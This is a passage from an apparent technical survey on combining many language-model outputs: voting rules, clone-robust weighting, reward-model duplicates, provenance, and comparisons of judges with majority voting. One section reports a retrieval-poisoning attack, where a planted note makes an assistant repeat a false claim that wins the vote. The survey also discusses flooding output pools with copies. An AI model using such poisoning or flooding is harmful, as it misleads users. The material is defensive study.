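Plurality returns B with four first choices. Without A2, it would return A1 with five. Instant runoff returns A1 in both cases. With A2 included, it removes A2 first and transfers A2's ballots to A1, then removes C, and A1 beats B by 8 to 4. Clones are adjacent on every ballot, so when the rule removes one, its votes go to another remaining clone.

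The Borda count has the opposite weakness. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue. Each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, so blue wins by 3 to 2. If green then appears just below red on every ballot, red wins with 7 points to 6 for blue and 2 for green. Green is a clone of red that no one ranks first, and it gives red an extra point on every ballot.

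Three other rules that are independent of clones use the margins of the head-to-head contests:

- Ranked pairs accepts the majorities one at a time, from largest to smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The winner is the candidate that no accepted majority defeats.
- The Schulze method looks at chains of majorities from one candidate to another and measures each chain by its smallest margin. A candidate wins if its strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.
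- Split Cycle finds every cycle and discards the smallest majority in each. The candidates that no remaining majority defeats are the winners.

In the 12 ballots, A1 and A2 each beat B by 8 to 4, B beats C by 9 to 3, and C beats each of A1 and A2 by 7 to 5. All three rules in effect set aside C's narrow victories and return A2, which beats A1 by 9 to 3. The three rules always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Holliday's theorem from the first section therefore implies that, under each rule, either an extra vote for the winner can sometimes make it lose, or there are some ties that one more voter cannot settle.

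When two margins are equal in ranked pairs, the order in which the rule accepts them can change the result. The original version returns every candidate that wins under some order, and it is not independent of clones. Using one fixed ballot to break all such ties makes the rule independent of clones. This gives one voter a special role, which would be unfair in a public election but matters less with a panel of judges.

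Instant runoff elected the right group in this example but the wrong member, since nine of the 12 ballots rank A2 above A1. Independence of clones permits this because it only protects the group's chance of winning. A stronger axiom, **composition consistency**, requires a rule to give the same result as a two-stage process that first treats each clone group as one candidate and then applies the rule again within the winning group to choose a member. For a language model, A1 and A2 could be two versions of the same solution, and composition consistency would also protect the user from receiving the worse one.

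Berker and colleagues prove that composition consistency implies independence of clones, and that instant runoff, Schulze and Split Cycle satisfy independence of clones but not composition consistency. In one of their examples, Schulze and Split Cycle leave two clones tied although eight of the 15 voters prefer one to the other. Ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaking ballot satisfies both axioms. Berker and colleagues also show that any rule that treats all candidates alike can be made composition-consistent by finding the clone groups and running the rule on one level of groups at a time. The modified rule still elects Condorcet winners if the original did, but it may lose monotonicity.

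These guarantees apply only to exact clones. Outputs that are similar but not identical need other methods, which the next section covers. Even identical answers may not appear as clones in ranked ballots. If a parser treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, a clone-independent rule helps only if each ballot lists both forms side by side, and a model that has just written 1/2 is unlikely to add 0.5 as its second choice.

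### A better ranking that loses

Instant runoff violates the ranked version of score monotonicity. Suppose 17 responses rank three answers.

| Number of ballots | Original ranking | Changed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A > B > C | A > B > C |
| 5 | C > A > B | C > A > B |
| 4 | B > C > A | B > C > A |
| 2 | B > A > C | A > B > C |

Originally, C has the fewest first choices, so its five ballots go to A, which beats B by 11 to 6. If A moves from second to first on the last two ballots, B has the fewest first choices instead. B's four remaining ballots then go to C, which beats A by 9 to 8, so A loses because it was ranked higher on two ballots.

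Instant runoff satisfies support monotonicity. An extra ballot with the winner in first place adds one to the winner's count in every round and changes no other count, so the other answers drop out in the same order. If a system uses ranked self-consistency with instant runoff, the winner therefore still wins when the system adds a response that ranks it first. But the winner may lose when an existing response changes to rank it higher. Under the Borda count and mean reciprocal rank, the winner still wins in both cases, because a higher place always earns at least as many points.

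### Maximal lotteries

When preferences form a cycle, any single winner loses to some other candidate. A maximal lottery picks the winner at random instead, with probabilities that no rival can beat on average. Let $M_{ij}$ be the number of voters who prefer candidate $i$ to $j$, minus the number who prefer $j$ to $i$. A lottery with probabilities $p_i$ is maximal if

$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every candidate } j.$$

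Maximal lotteries are the optimal mixed strategies of a game in which two players each choose a candidate and the winner's payoff is the margin by which their candidate beats the other. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery selects it with probability 1. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries as a goal for training language models on the preferences of people who disagree, but the definition also works for a small pool of outputs.

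In a three-way cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A1 and A2 in the 12 ballots count as one candidate, A, the margins are 4 for A over B, 6 for B over C, and 2 for C over A. The lottery gives A a probability of 6/12, B 2/12 and C 4/12. Against B, for example, A contributes $\frac{6}{12} \times 4 = 2$ and C contributes $\frac{4}{12} \times (-6) = -2$, so the lottery's expected margin over B is 0.

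Splitting A back into its two clones leaves B at 2/12 and C at 4/12. A2 gets all of A's 6/12 because a majority prefers it to A1. If the ballots were evenly divided between the two clones, any division of the 6/12 between them would give a maximal lottery. If A had three clones that formed a cycle, they would divide the 6/12 by the same rule as A, B and C. Clones have identical margins against every outsider, so dividing probability among them cannot change how the lottery performs against B or C, and their shares depend only on the contests between them. In the equal-margin cycle of X, Y and Z, adding the copy X′ would also leave Y and Z with one third each, whereas the random bracket moved all of Y's chance to Z.

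This protection can lower accuracy on questions with one right answer. A lottery's expected accuracy is an average over the candidates it might return, so it can't exceed that of always returning the candidate most likely to be right. The system must also compare every pair of outputs, which takes 28 matches instead of seven when there are eight outputs.

Maximal lotteries also violate a version of score monotonicity. If A's margin over B grows from 4 to 6 and the other margins stay the same, A's probability falls from 50% to 43%, while C's rises from 33% to 43%. C gains from A's larger margin over B because C beats A.

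## Discounting near-duplicate outputs

Suppose a system samples ten responses to a request for advice. Six give the right advice in six different wordings, and four give the same wrong advice in identical words. If the system counts identical strings, the wrong advice wins by four votes to one. If it groups the responses by meaning, the right advice wins by six votes to four. Grouping by meaning stops equivalent answers from splitting the vote, but it does not stop flooding, because three more copies of the wrong response would make the wrong advice win by seven votes to six.

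### Grouping by meaning

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, measured vote splitting in an assistant that answers questions about company policy from stored notes, one of which an attacker has planted. The assistant answers each question five times, using a different random subset of the notes each time, and takes a vote. Answers based on the planted note repeat the same false claim, while the others vary in wording, so two matching false answers can beat the other three.

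In one run of 15 scenarios, the false claim won 93.3% of the time when Sharma counted answers by matching strings. It won 13.3% of the time when a language-model judge first labelled each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system counted the labels. Both methods used the same answers, so the difference came entirely from how they were counted. But the 13.3% figure was unusually low, since the false claim won 37.8% of the label votes over 450 trials. Sharma did not repeat string matching on that scale, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

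Sharma also argues that a false answer would usually win even if it appeared only once, because honest answers rarely match each other exactly. But a single false answer would tie with the honest ones, so it would need a second copy or a lucky tie-break to win. The labels are also limited because they require a judge that can recognise the false claim, which is difficult when nobody knows the right answer in advance.

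Semantic cluster voting, the method in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, groups responses by meaning without such labels. An embedding model converts each response into a vector, a list of numbers, so that responses with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system starts with every response in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. It then finds the largest jump in distance between one merge and the next, and undoes every merge after it. For example, if five responses merge at distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.40, the system undoes only the last merge and keeps two groups. From the larger group, it returns the response that is most similar to the others on average.

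For mathematics, the system groups the extracted answers instead of the full solutions and returns the most common answer in the largest group. On 200 problems from MATH-500, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59% to 67.5% with 32 samples. On open-ended prompts, the largest average gain among three small models was 0.30 points on a ten-point scale. Grouping itself contributed almost nothing. A plain vote, which for text means choosing the response most similar to all the others, scored 7.93 on open-ended prompts, against 7.91 with grouping. Both methods reached 74% on a set of 50 mathematics problems.

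The open-ended responses hardly varied. When the researchers asked "Should I buy a horse?", all 64 responses had the same framing and differed only in the factors they listed. Across the open-ended prompts, the largest group typically contained 97% of the responses, compared with 38% for the same model before instruction tuning. The exact contrast is uncertain because the paper gives both figures for eight samples per prompt, and eight samples cannot produce a median of 97%. Raising the temperature made the responses more varied but lowered the quality of a single response by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17 points.

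Grouping full responses can also hide disagreement. Two responses that give different dates in otherwise identical sentences may have almost the same vector, and the system would then count a right answer and a wrong one as agreeing. Where reasonable people disagree, the largest group may represent only the most common opinion, and the user receives it with no sign that the system discarded others.

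### Clone-robust weights

Any fixed grouping has a sharp boundary, so a small change in wording can merge two groups or split one. Rules that resist exact clones can be equally sensitive. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that an approximate clone can change a maximal lottery no matter how close it is to the original. For example, if X and Y tie, a maximal lottery can give each a probability of one half. If a new version of X then beats both by a single vote, it gets a probability of 1 and Y's probability falls to 0.

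A gradual discount avoids the sharp boundary. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, developed one for AI benchmarks, where several similar tests can give one skill too much influence on the total score. The designer first chooses a measure of distance between items. A weighting function then gives each item a share of a total weight of 1. Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose five axioms for it:

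- **Positivity**: every item has a weight above zero.
- **Symmetry**: items in equivalent positions have equal weights.
- **Clone fairness**: items that are very close together have similar weights.
- **Continuity**: moving the items slightly changes their weights only slightly.
- **Locality**: adding a near-duplicate of an item hardly affects items at least a distance $\alpha$ away from it.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a more obvious requirement, that a cluster keep the same total weight when it gains a near-duplicate, is too strong. Suppose one item is alone and three others are close together, so the cluster should have a total weight of about 1/2. If two of the three almost coincide, they count as one item, and the weights in the cluster are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives each of them 1/6. As the cluster shrinks, the two arrangements become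 almost identical, but their weights remain different. Locality avoids this conflict because it does not specify each item's share of the cluster's weight.

The first paper constructs such weights only for ordinary Euclidean space. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, give a method that works with any distance measure:

1. Choose a radius $r$ and link every pair of items that are at most $r$ apart.
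2. Put two items in the same class if they have a link to each other and share all their other links.
3. Give every class the same total weight, and divide it equally among the items in the class.
4. Average each item's weight over all radii from 0 to $\alpha$.

Their application is a news feed that an influence campaign floods with similar posts, but the method also works for a pool of outputs. In the pool of ten responses, suppose the right wordings are all 0.1 apart, the identical wrong responses are at distance 0 from each other, and right and wrong responses are 1 apart. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5, and give all radii equal importance. Radii below 0.1 make up a fifth of the range. At those radii, the six right wordings form six classes and the wrong copies form one. At larger radii there are only two classes, one right and one wrong. The total weight of the right responses is therefore

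$$0.2 \times \tfrac{6}{7} + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.571.$$

The same calculation gives the totals for other pools, if different wordings of the same advice are always 0.1 apart.

| Right responses | Wrong responses | Total weight, right | Total weight, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wordings | 4 identical copies | **0.571** | 0.429 |
| 6 wordings | 7 identical copies | **0.571** | 0.429 |
| 6 wordings | 7 wordings | 0.492 | **0.508** |
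| 6 wordings | 1,000 wordings | 0.401 | **0.599** |
| 60 wordings | 1 response | **0.597** | 0.403 |

Exact copies of a response add no weight. Rewording the wrong response seven ways can win a close vote, but no number of rewordings can raise its weight above 0.6. This limit matters when the weights multiply scores, because a large group of poor responses can then increase its total by only a limited factor. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that sixty responses that agree have less than one and a half times the weight of a single response that disagrees, even if the sixty are independent.

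An attacker can escape the discount by spreading the variants out. Suppose three wrong responses lie on a line, with 0.3 between neighbours and 0.6 between the two ends. A radius of 0.5 or less doesn't link the two ends, so no two of the responses have the same links, and they count as three classes. If the only other response is far from all three, the wrong responses get three quarters of the weight.

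Berriaud and colleagues prove a general limit on flooding. Suppose a pool has $n$ items before the flood, and every added variant lies within a distance $\rho$ of the target. With all radii equally important, the target and its variants together have at most the weight that items within $\alpha$ of the target had before the flood, plus

$$\frac{2n^2\rho}{\alpha}.$$

The limit does not depend on the number of variants, but it is often too loose to be useful. In the paper's simulation, with 26 posts and a $\rho$ of $0.05\alpha$, the extra term is 67.6, although the total weight of all posts is 1. Even so, when the campaign added twenty variants in the simulation, clone-robust weights gave it only about as much of the feed as a few independent posts, compared with nearly half under equal weights. The method also reduced the weight of six similar posts from independent users. Berriaud and colleagues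 acknowledge that this is unavoidable if the distance measure cannot distinguish coordinated posts from genuine agreement.

### Duplicates in a reward model's training data

Best-of-N ignores exact copies in the pool, but duplicates can still affect it through the reward model's training data. Designers usually fit a reward model to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers response $y$ to response $z$ with probability

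$$\sigma(r(y)-r(z)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. Training looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof of the result mentioned earlier, that these rewards rank responses by their Borda scores. Suppose training can set each response's reward freely, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the true probability that a random person prefers $y$ to $z$. At the best fit, a small change in $r(y)$ cannot improve the likelihood. Setting the derivative to zero gives

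$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big],$$

where $z$ is a random response from the comparison data. The left side is the Borda score of $y$. The right side increases with $r(y)$ and depends on $y$ in no other way. A response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

The average includes every response in the data, so duplicates change it. In an example from *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, people prefer a to b 64% of the time, b to c 64% of the time, and c to a 55% of the time. Adding up each response's chances against all three, with 50% against itself, gives 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c to the data raises b's total by 0.64 but a's by only 0.45, so b leads 2.14 to 2.04. Best-of-N with this reward model would then return b from a pool of only a and b, although 64% of people prefer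 a. That pool has no duplicates, so no discount at the selection stage could detect the problem.

The paper corrects for near-duplicates by weighting the likelihood. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Training then multiplies each comparison's contribution to the likelihood by the weights of both responses. If a, b and c start with equal weights, adding a copy of c splits c's third between c and the copy. The weighted average chance of winning therefore stays at 0.53 for a and 0.50 for b.

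The paper proves that adding a near-duplicate changes every reward by an arbitrarily small amount if the new response is close enough to an existing one. The proof assumes that similar responses have similar rewards and that the data contain enough comparisons of every pair to reveal the true preferences. Real data sets rarely meet the second condition, because a newly generated response often appears in only one comparison.

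Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that these weights can differ greatly between neighbours. In the paper's own illustration, three responses are at corners of a unit square, and the one at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a response at (0.9, 1) reduces that weight to 0.025 and gives the new response 0.395. The learned rewards remain stable because the two responses perform similarly against all others. However, if the weights were used as vote weights for individual outputs, they would violate clone fairness.

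A case study tested the remedy on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of people, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers trained reward models on one data set with extra near-duplicates and one without. With standard training, adding the near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted likelihood, the average rewards hardly changed.

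The study used a single prompt and a deliberately unbalanced data set, so it shows that the problem can occur with real text but not how often. The weights also depend on which space of possible responses the designer chooses. The main test used a cube in the high-dimensional space of text embeddings, and most points in such a cube probably correspond to no real text. Other spaces gave similar results in this case.

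### Agreement cannot resist flooding

Each of these discounts reduces the influence of honest agreement as well as that of flooding. A short argument shows that no deterministic rule can avoid this trade-off if it uses only the outputs and their scores.

Suppose answer A has one output with a score of 0.9, answer B has one with a score of 0.5, and the rule returns A. Repeat B's output until the pool contains $k$ copies of it. If the rule returns A for every $k$, B loses however many copies there are, even if the scorer has badly overrated A and the copies are genuine samples. If the rule returns B for some $k$, anyone who can add $k-1$ copies to the original pool can make B win, even if A is right.

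The smallest such $k$ is both the number of honest outputs that must agree to overrule A and the number of outputs needed for a successful flood. It is 2 for majority voting and reward-weighted voting, and 8 for the confidence-comparison method of Hua and colleagues. Under best-of-N, no number of agreeing outputs is enough to overrule A. A designer can therefore make flooding harder only by requiring more honest outputs to agree. The argument also applies to paraphrases if honest paraphrases look like deliberate ones.

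Choosing at random does not remove the trade-off. If $k$ honest samples raise B's chance of winning from 10% to 60%, then $k-1$ added copies raise it by the same amount. A rule can treat the two cases differently only if it uses information about where the outputs came from.

### Copying and corroboration

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of evidence. In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. In Bara's version, one source of evidence appears to be several. Suppose three analysts predict that a company will default, one after examining its accounts, another its bank payments and the third its suppliers. Three others make the same prediction in different words after reading the same credit report. Each group supplies three predictions, but the second group has only one source of evidence.

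Let $\Theta$ be the unknown truth, $R$ the reports a system already has, and $Z$ a new report. Bara calls $Z$ an epistemic Sybil if

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0,$$

where $I$ is conditional mutual information, a measure of how much $Z$ reveals about $\Theta$ to someone who already knows $R$. The definition does not mention wording. A fresh argument in new language can be an epistemic Sybil, while a word-for-word match can be valuable evidence if its writer reached it independently.

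Reports alone are not always enough to tell these cases apart. Suppose a yes-or-no question has even prior odds, and two reports that are each right 70% of the time both say yes. If the second is a copy, the probability of yes remains 0.70. If the reports are independent, the probability is

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} = 0.845.$$

A system that receives only the two reports must give the same probability in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them. Similar wording may be evidence of copying, but it cannot show in general whether copying occurred.

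Counting all reports from one source as a single report would be a mistake too, because a second reading can correct errors in the first. Bara analyses a model in which a source differs from the truth by a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and each reader adds an independent error with variance $\nu^2$. The average of $m$ readings of one source has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\nu^2}{m}.$$

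More readings reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged. If both variances are 1, one reading has an error variance of 2, and more readings of the same source cannot reduce it below 1. One reading from each of two independent sources is enough to reach 1. If the readers share some of their errors, as copies of one language model may, the limit is higher. In this model, the formula for the effective number of votes gives exactly the right discount.

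Bara tested these predictions with a small language model that read memos about the revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave the revenue of one segment directly and the others through a percentage and a growth rate, so the model had to calculate the total. A program then turned one or more of the model's reports into an interval that was supposed to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report, the interval contained the true revenue in 94.0% of 300 cases. With 32 reports on the same memo, treated as independent, it contained the true revenue in only 26.3%. The extra reports made the interval much narrower but hardly improved the estimate.

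A program that accounted for the fact that all the reports came from one memo did much better, with coverage between 85.0% and 94.0%. Most of the remaining error seems to come from mistakes that the model repeated. On separate data, Bara estimated a correlation of 0.72 between the reading errors of different reports on the same memo. Correcting for this correlation restored coverage to between 94.0% and 95.3%, although Bara added the correction only after seeing the simpler method fail. When Bara used 16 reports from 16 different memos, the program that assumed independence had the same coverage as the other program, 92.7%, so the number of reports did not itself cause the overconfidence.

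These results concern confidence in an estimate, but the same mistake can also change which output is chosen when some sources contribute more reports than others. If two independent documents support A and one supports B, B wins a plain vote when its document is read three times and the other two are read once each.

A further experiment tested whether deduplication by text similarity could identify the reports' origins. Each set had four reports, based on either one memo or four. Bara replaced the model's written reasoning with template text, in either similar or varied wording, and a program grouped the reports by the similarity of that text. Varied wording added 1.425 groups on average. Using four memos instead of one added 0.040, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

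With a threshold chosen to balance the conditions, the program wrongly merged 62% of pairs from different memos with similar wording and wrongly separated 85% of pairs from the same memo with varied wording. No threshold reduced the larger of these error rates below 85%. The test was deliberately severe, because the templates contained no information about the memos. It confirms that this kind of deduplication responds to wording, but not how often wording causes errors in ordinary use, where text from the same source may share distinctive details.

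### What provenance records would add

A provenance record lists what went into an output, such as the model, the prompt, the documents it retrieved and any other outputs it read. If the records are reliable, a rule can use them to distinguish honest agreement from a flood of copies. One simple way is to give each source one vote, divided among its outputs. In the pool with six right responses and seven wrong ones, if the right responses came from six agents and the wrong ones from a single agent, the right advice wins by 6 to 1, and the single agent would still have only one vote if it submitted more copies.

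Giving each source one vote is cautious because it ignores any accuracy gained when repeated readings correct each other's errors. A more accurate discount requires estimating how strongly reports from the same source depend on each other. Bara emphasises that records alone do not provide this estimate. In the memo experiment, knowing the source removed most of the overconfidence, but restoring nearly full coverage also required the measured correlation between readings.

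If all the outputs are samples from one model with one prompt, we can use the records to confirm that nobody added copies on purpose. We then have no reason to discount repetition as flooding, although the samples can still share an error, as discussed in the section on majority voting.

Even complete records of documents leave some dependence hidden, because two documents with no recorded connection may rely on the same unrecorded source. Knowledge stored in a model's weights can also make a report more informative than its documents. If a model corrects an error in a text it was only supposed to paraphrase, its output contains new evidence, although the record lists no new document. Bara used fictional companies to keep models' stored knowledge out of the experiment.

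Participants can also manipulate records. If independent sources have more influence, participants have a reason to hide that their reports share an origin. Cryptographic signatures partly address this problem. In Sharma's assistant, the server signs each note that arrives through an authorised route, and the assistant ignores notes without a valid signature. Unsigned false notes had succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, and this check reduced their success rate to zero. Signature checks alone did not stop false notes from authorised users, because those notes had valid signatures. A valid signature is not evidence that a note is true or that its author had independent evidence.

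## Several rules on the same candidate pools

The experiments so far used different models, questions and scorers, so their accuracy figures do not show which rule is best. A fair comparison applies every rule to the same outputs. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 81,390 stored pools of eight outputs, five pools for each of 16,278 multiple-choice questions. About three quarters of the questions come from MMLU-Pro. The rest come from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, MedXpertQA (medicine) and MuSR (reasoning problems such as murder mysteries).

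The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the outputs and judged them. For each pool, the judge read the question and the eight explanations in random order, without the selected answers, and ranked the explanations from best to worst. Ji and colleagues then applied different rules to the stored pools and rankings, so only the rule changed.

### From a vote to the judge's first choice

Ji and colleagues used the same rank weights as Kang and colleagues, $(k - r + 1)^t$ for the output at rank $r$ in a pool of $k$, but took the ranks from the judge instead of the model's own confidence. Setting $t = 0$ gives majority voting. At $t = 2$, the weights in a pool of eight are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1, so the second and third outputs can outvote the first by 85 to 64 if they give the same answer. At $t = 4$, the first output's answer can lose only if the second, third and fourth outputs all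 give the same different answer.

At $t = 5$, the first output has weight $8^5 = 32{,}768$, while the other seven total 29,008. The judge's first choice therefore always wins, and Ji and colleagues call this setting first-ranked selection. This guarantee depends on pool size and fails with nine outputs, where the first has weight 59,049 and the other eight total 61,776. With 16 outputs, the smallest whole-number exponent that guarantees the first output wins is 11.

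Keeping $t = 5$ while the pool grows can therefore violate support monotonicity, just as other rank weights can. If the top output supports A and the other seven support B, adding a ninth output that supports A in last place changes the winner from A to B, by 61,775 to 59,050. Directly returning the judge's first choice avoids this particular reversal.

Another problem is that the judge reads the whole pool at once, so adding an output, even an exact copy, might change how the judge orders the others. Best-of-N is independent of exact clones when its scorer rates each output separately, but this independence is not guaranteed when a judge ranks a list.

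### Accuracy of the rules

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random output | 42.53% |
| First output after shuffling the judge's ranking | 42.47% |
| Majority voting ($t = 0$) | 63.82% |
| Hybrids of votes and ranks ($t = 2$ to $4$) | 70.82–70.95% |
| Judge's first choice ($t = 5$) | 69.04% |

The shuffled ranking did no better than a random pick, so the judge's gain came from its ordering. The judge's first choice beat majority voting on all five benchmarks, by 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro at the least and 10.6 on MuSR at the most. The hybrids added almost two more points because they let several well-ranked outputs outweigh a mistaken first choice. Ji and colleagues compared the exponents on the test questions, but the results for $t = 2$ to $4$ are so close that this could have inflated the best result only slightly. The best exponent varied between benchmarks and between pairs of generator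 and judge.

The judge helped most when correct outputs were in the minority. The next table groups the questions by the share of collected outputs that were correct.

| Share of right outputs | Questions | Judge's first choice compared with majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0%, below 12.5% | 2,407 | +6.02 points |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | 10,269 | +7.87 points |
| Above 62.5%, below 100% | 3,239 | −3.22 points |

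The lead of the judge's first choice over majority voting also depended on pool size. It was 13.5 points with two outputs, but a vote between two outputs is no better than a random pick, because they either agree or tie. The lead fell to 0.75 points with 14 outputs and −0.34 with 16, and neither figure differs clearly from zero. The extra cost of judging rose from 10 cents per 1,000 additional right answers with two outputs to $6.28 with 14. This comparison did not include the hybrids, which might still have an advantage in larger pools.

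In pools of six where fewer than a quarter of the outputs were right, the judge outscored majority voting by 40.1 points. Such a pool has exactly one right output, which can win a vote only if all six answers differ and the tie-break selects it. When at least a quarter were right, majority voting outscored the judge by 4.0 points.

Changing the generator had an even larger effect. Ji and colleagues had another model, Mimo v2.5, answer 11,241 of the questions 16 times each and kept DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. When Mimo reasoned at length before answering, majority voting scored 61.8% and the judge's first choice 64.8%. With that reasoning switched off, majority voting scored 20.3% and the judge's first choice 57.7%.

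### Why the judge ranked below chance

Ji and colleagues also measured how often the judge ranked a right output above a wrong one from the same pool. Random ordering would do so 50% of the time. The judge's rate was 90.7% on MMLU-Pro and 83.6% on GPQA, but it fell below 50% on the questions where right outputs were rarest. Averaged over four benchmarks, its accuracy was halfway between chance and its upper level when 14.7% of a question's outputs were right.

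The number of right outputs in the pool does not explain this. In pools with exactly two right and six wrong outputs, the judge still did worse on questions the generator usually got wrong. Ji and colleagues suggest that right and wrong explanations are harder to tell apart on those questions. That would explain a fall to 50%, but a judge that ranks below chance must find the wrong explanations more convincing.

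A test on 713 pools with a minority of right outputs suggests why. The judge ranked the right output higher in 68.4% of pairs when given both answers and explanations, and in 65.4% when given only the answers. Explanations therefore added little, and the judge seems to have relied largely on its own judgment of which answer was right. On a question that the model nearly always gets wrong, that judgment is probably wrong too, so the judge ranks outputs with the common wrong answer highest. It did make some use of the explanations, since its accuracy fell to 48.2% when Ji and colleagues attached each explanation to a different answer.

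Some of the rare right outputs may also have deserved a low rank. Ji and colleagues checked only the final answer, so a lucky guess with a bad argument counted as right. A few answer keys may be wrong, in which case the judge was right to reject the official answer.

This is consistent with the judge's six-point lead on questions where fewer than one output in eight was right. Majority voting almost always fails on those questions, so even a poor judge can beat it.

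### Prompts that steered the samples

To vary the outputs, Ji and colleagues used each generation prompt to ask the model to consider one answer option, rotating through A, B, C and so on. The model could choose another option if it could not defend the suggested one. They also drew extra samples, up to 128 per question, when a question had too few right or wrong outputs. As a result, only 363 of the 16,278 questions had outputs that were all right or all wrong. These methods are useful for studying a judge, which requires both right and wrong outputs, but they make majority voting look weaker than it would in an ordinary system.

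The suggestions seem to have lowered accuracy a great deal. A randomly chosen output was correct 42.5% of the time. Even if every correct output had answered an MMLU-Pro question, accuracy on MMLU-Pro would have been only 57.5%. DeepSeek, the model's developer, reports 83.0% on that benchmark without extended reasoning and up to 86.4% with it.

In a separate experiment by Ji and colleagues, a single answer from DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on 39.9% of the MedXpertQA questions. At this rate and those above, one ordinary answer per question would be right on 67% to 70% of the whole set, even if every answer on the other three benchmarks were wrong. It would probably match or beat every rule in the replay, including the hybrids at 70.95%. The estimate is rough, because DeepSeek used different prompts and Ji and colleagues used a preview version of the model.

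Steering can make a majority vote need more samples without changing its eventual winner. Suppose a model gives the right one of ten options 50% of the time and a particular wrong one 30% of the time. If rotating suggestions determine six outputs out of ten, those shares fall to 26% and 18%. The right answer still leads and would win a large enough vote, but the vote needs about 3.5 times as many samples to be equally reliable, according to the bound in the section on majority voting. This may partly explain why majority voting did badly in small pools and caught up by 14 outputs.

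It may also explain the extreme result of 20.3% for Mimo without reasoning. If that model usually accepted the suggested option, its votes would be spread across the options even when it could answer the question correctly, and the result would be weak evidence about ordinary majority voting.

Another experiment in the same study provides similar evidence. Five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered the MedXpertQA questions, and Ji and colleagues describe no rotating suggestions for this experiment. Majority voting scored 41.1%. When the copies could revise their answers after reading each other's, and a judge then chose the final answer, accuracy was 42.2%. The gain was 1.1 points, compared with 7.9 for the judge's first choice on the same benchmark in the replay. A larger gain was possible, since at least one initial answer was right on a further 13% to 14% of the questions. The procedures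 differ in several ways, so steering is only one possible cause of the gap between the two gains.

### Majority voting against judges and reward models

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) compared selection rules on five outputs per question, sampled without suggested answers. The model that wrote the outputs also judged them, reading the last 5,000 characters of each output's reasoning. The table shows the version in which the judge compared all five at once.

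| Rule | GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random output | 76.3% | 64.0% | 86.0% | 67.7% |
| Highest self-certainty | 75.8% | 63.1% | 87.5% | 67.7% |
| Highest score from a reward model (INF-ORM) | 79.8% | 70.4% | 89.4% | 68.4% |
| Judge | 81.3% | 72.9% | 88.1% | 69.1% |
| Majority voting | 85.4% | 76.7% | 88.8% | 70.1% |
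| At least one right output | 91.0% | 85.0% | 92.7% | 86.0% |

Majority voting led by about four points in the first two columns. In the other two, the differences are too small to separate it from the best alternatives. A knockout tournament between the outputs raised the judge's accuracy to 82.9% in the first column and 70.2% in the last. On AIME 2024, the judge's accuracy with Phi-4-reasoning was 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for majority voting.

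Komiyama and colleagues report intervals of one to three points, which reflect variation between 16 repeated trials but not the uncertainty from using only 30 AIME problems per year. A different set of problems could therefore change the order of the rules.

In both studies, majority voting did well when most outputs were right. AIME also suits voting because its answers are whole numbers up to 999, so errors can scatter widely, whereas GPQA has only four options. The studies disagree most on GPQA. The judge's first choice beat majority voting by 5.9 points in the replay, while the judges in *Best-of-∞* came within a point of majority voting on the Diamond subset. Steered samples are a likely reason for much of this gap, though the models also differ.

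Voting can also use fewer samples if the number varies by question. Komiyama and colleagues stopped sampling each question once the leading answer was likely enough to be the model's most common one. On MATH-500, this averaged about ten samples per question and was as accurate as a fixed 100. Ji and colleagues gave every question the same number of samples in their compute comparison, which overstates how much compute voting needs.

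### Passing votes to similar groups

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* tests a delegation rule meant to improve on majority voting without a judge or a reward model. The researchers drew 128 outputs for each of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group has one vote for its most common answer. The more a group's eight outputs agree, the larger the share $\alpha$ of its vote it keeps. The rest goes to other groups with similar reasoning, as measured by text embeddings. Those groups keep part of what they receive and pass on the remainder, until all the votes have been assigned to answers.

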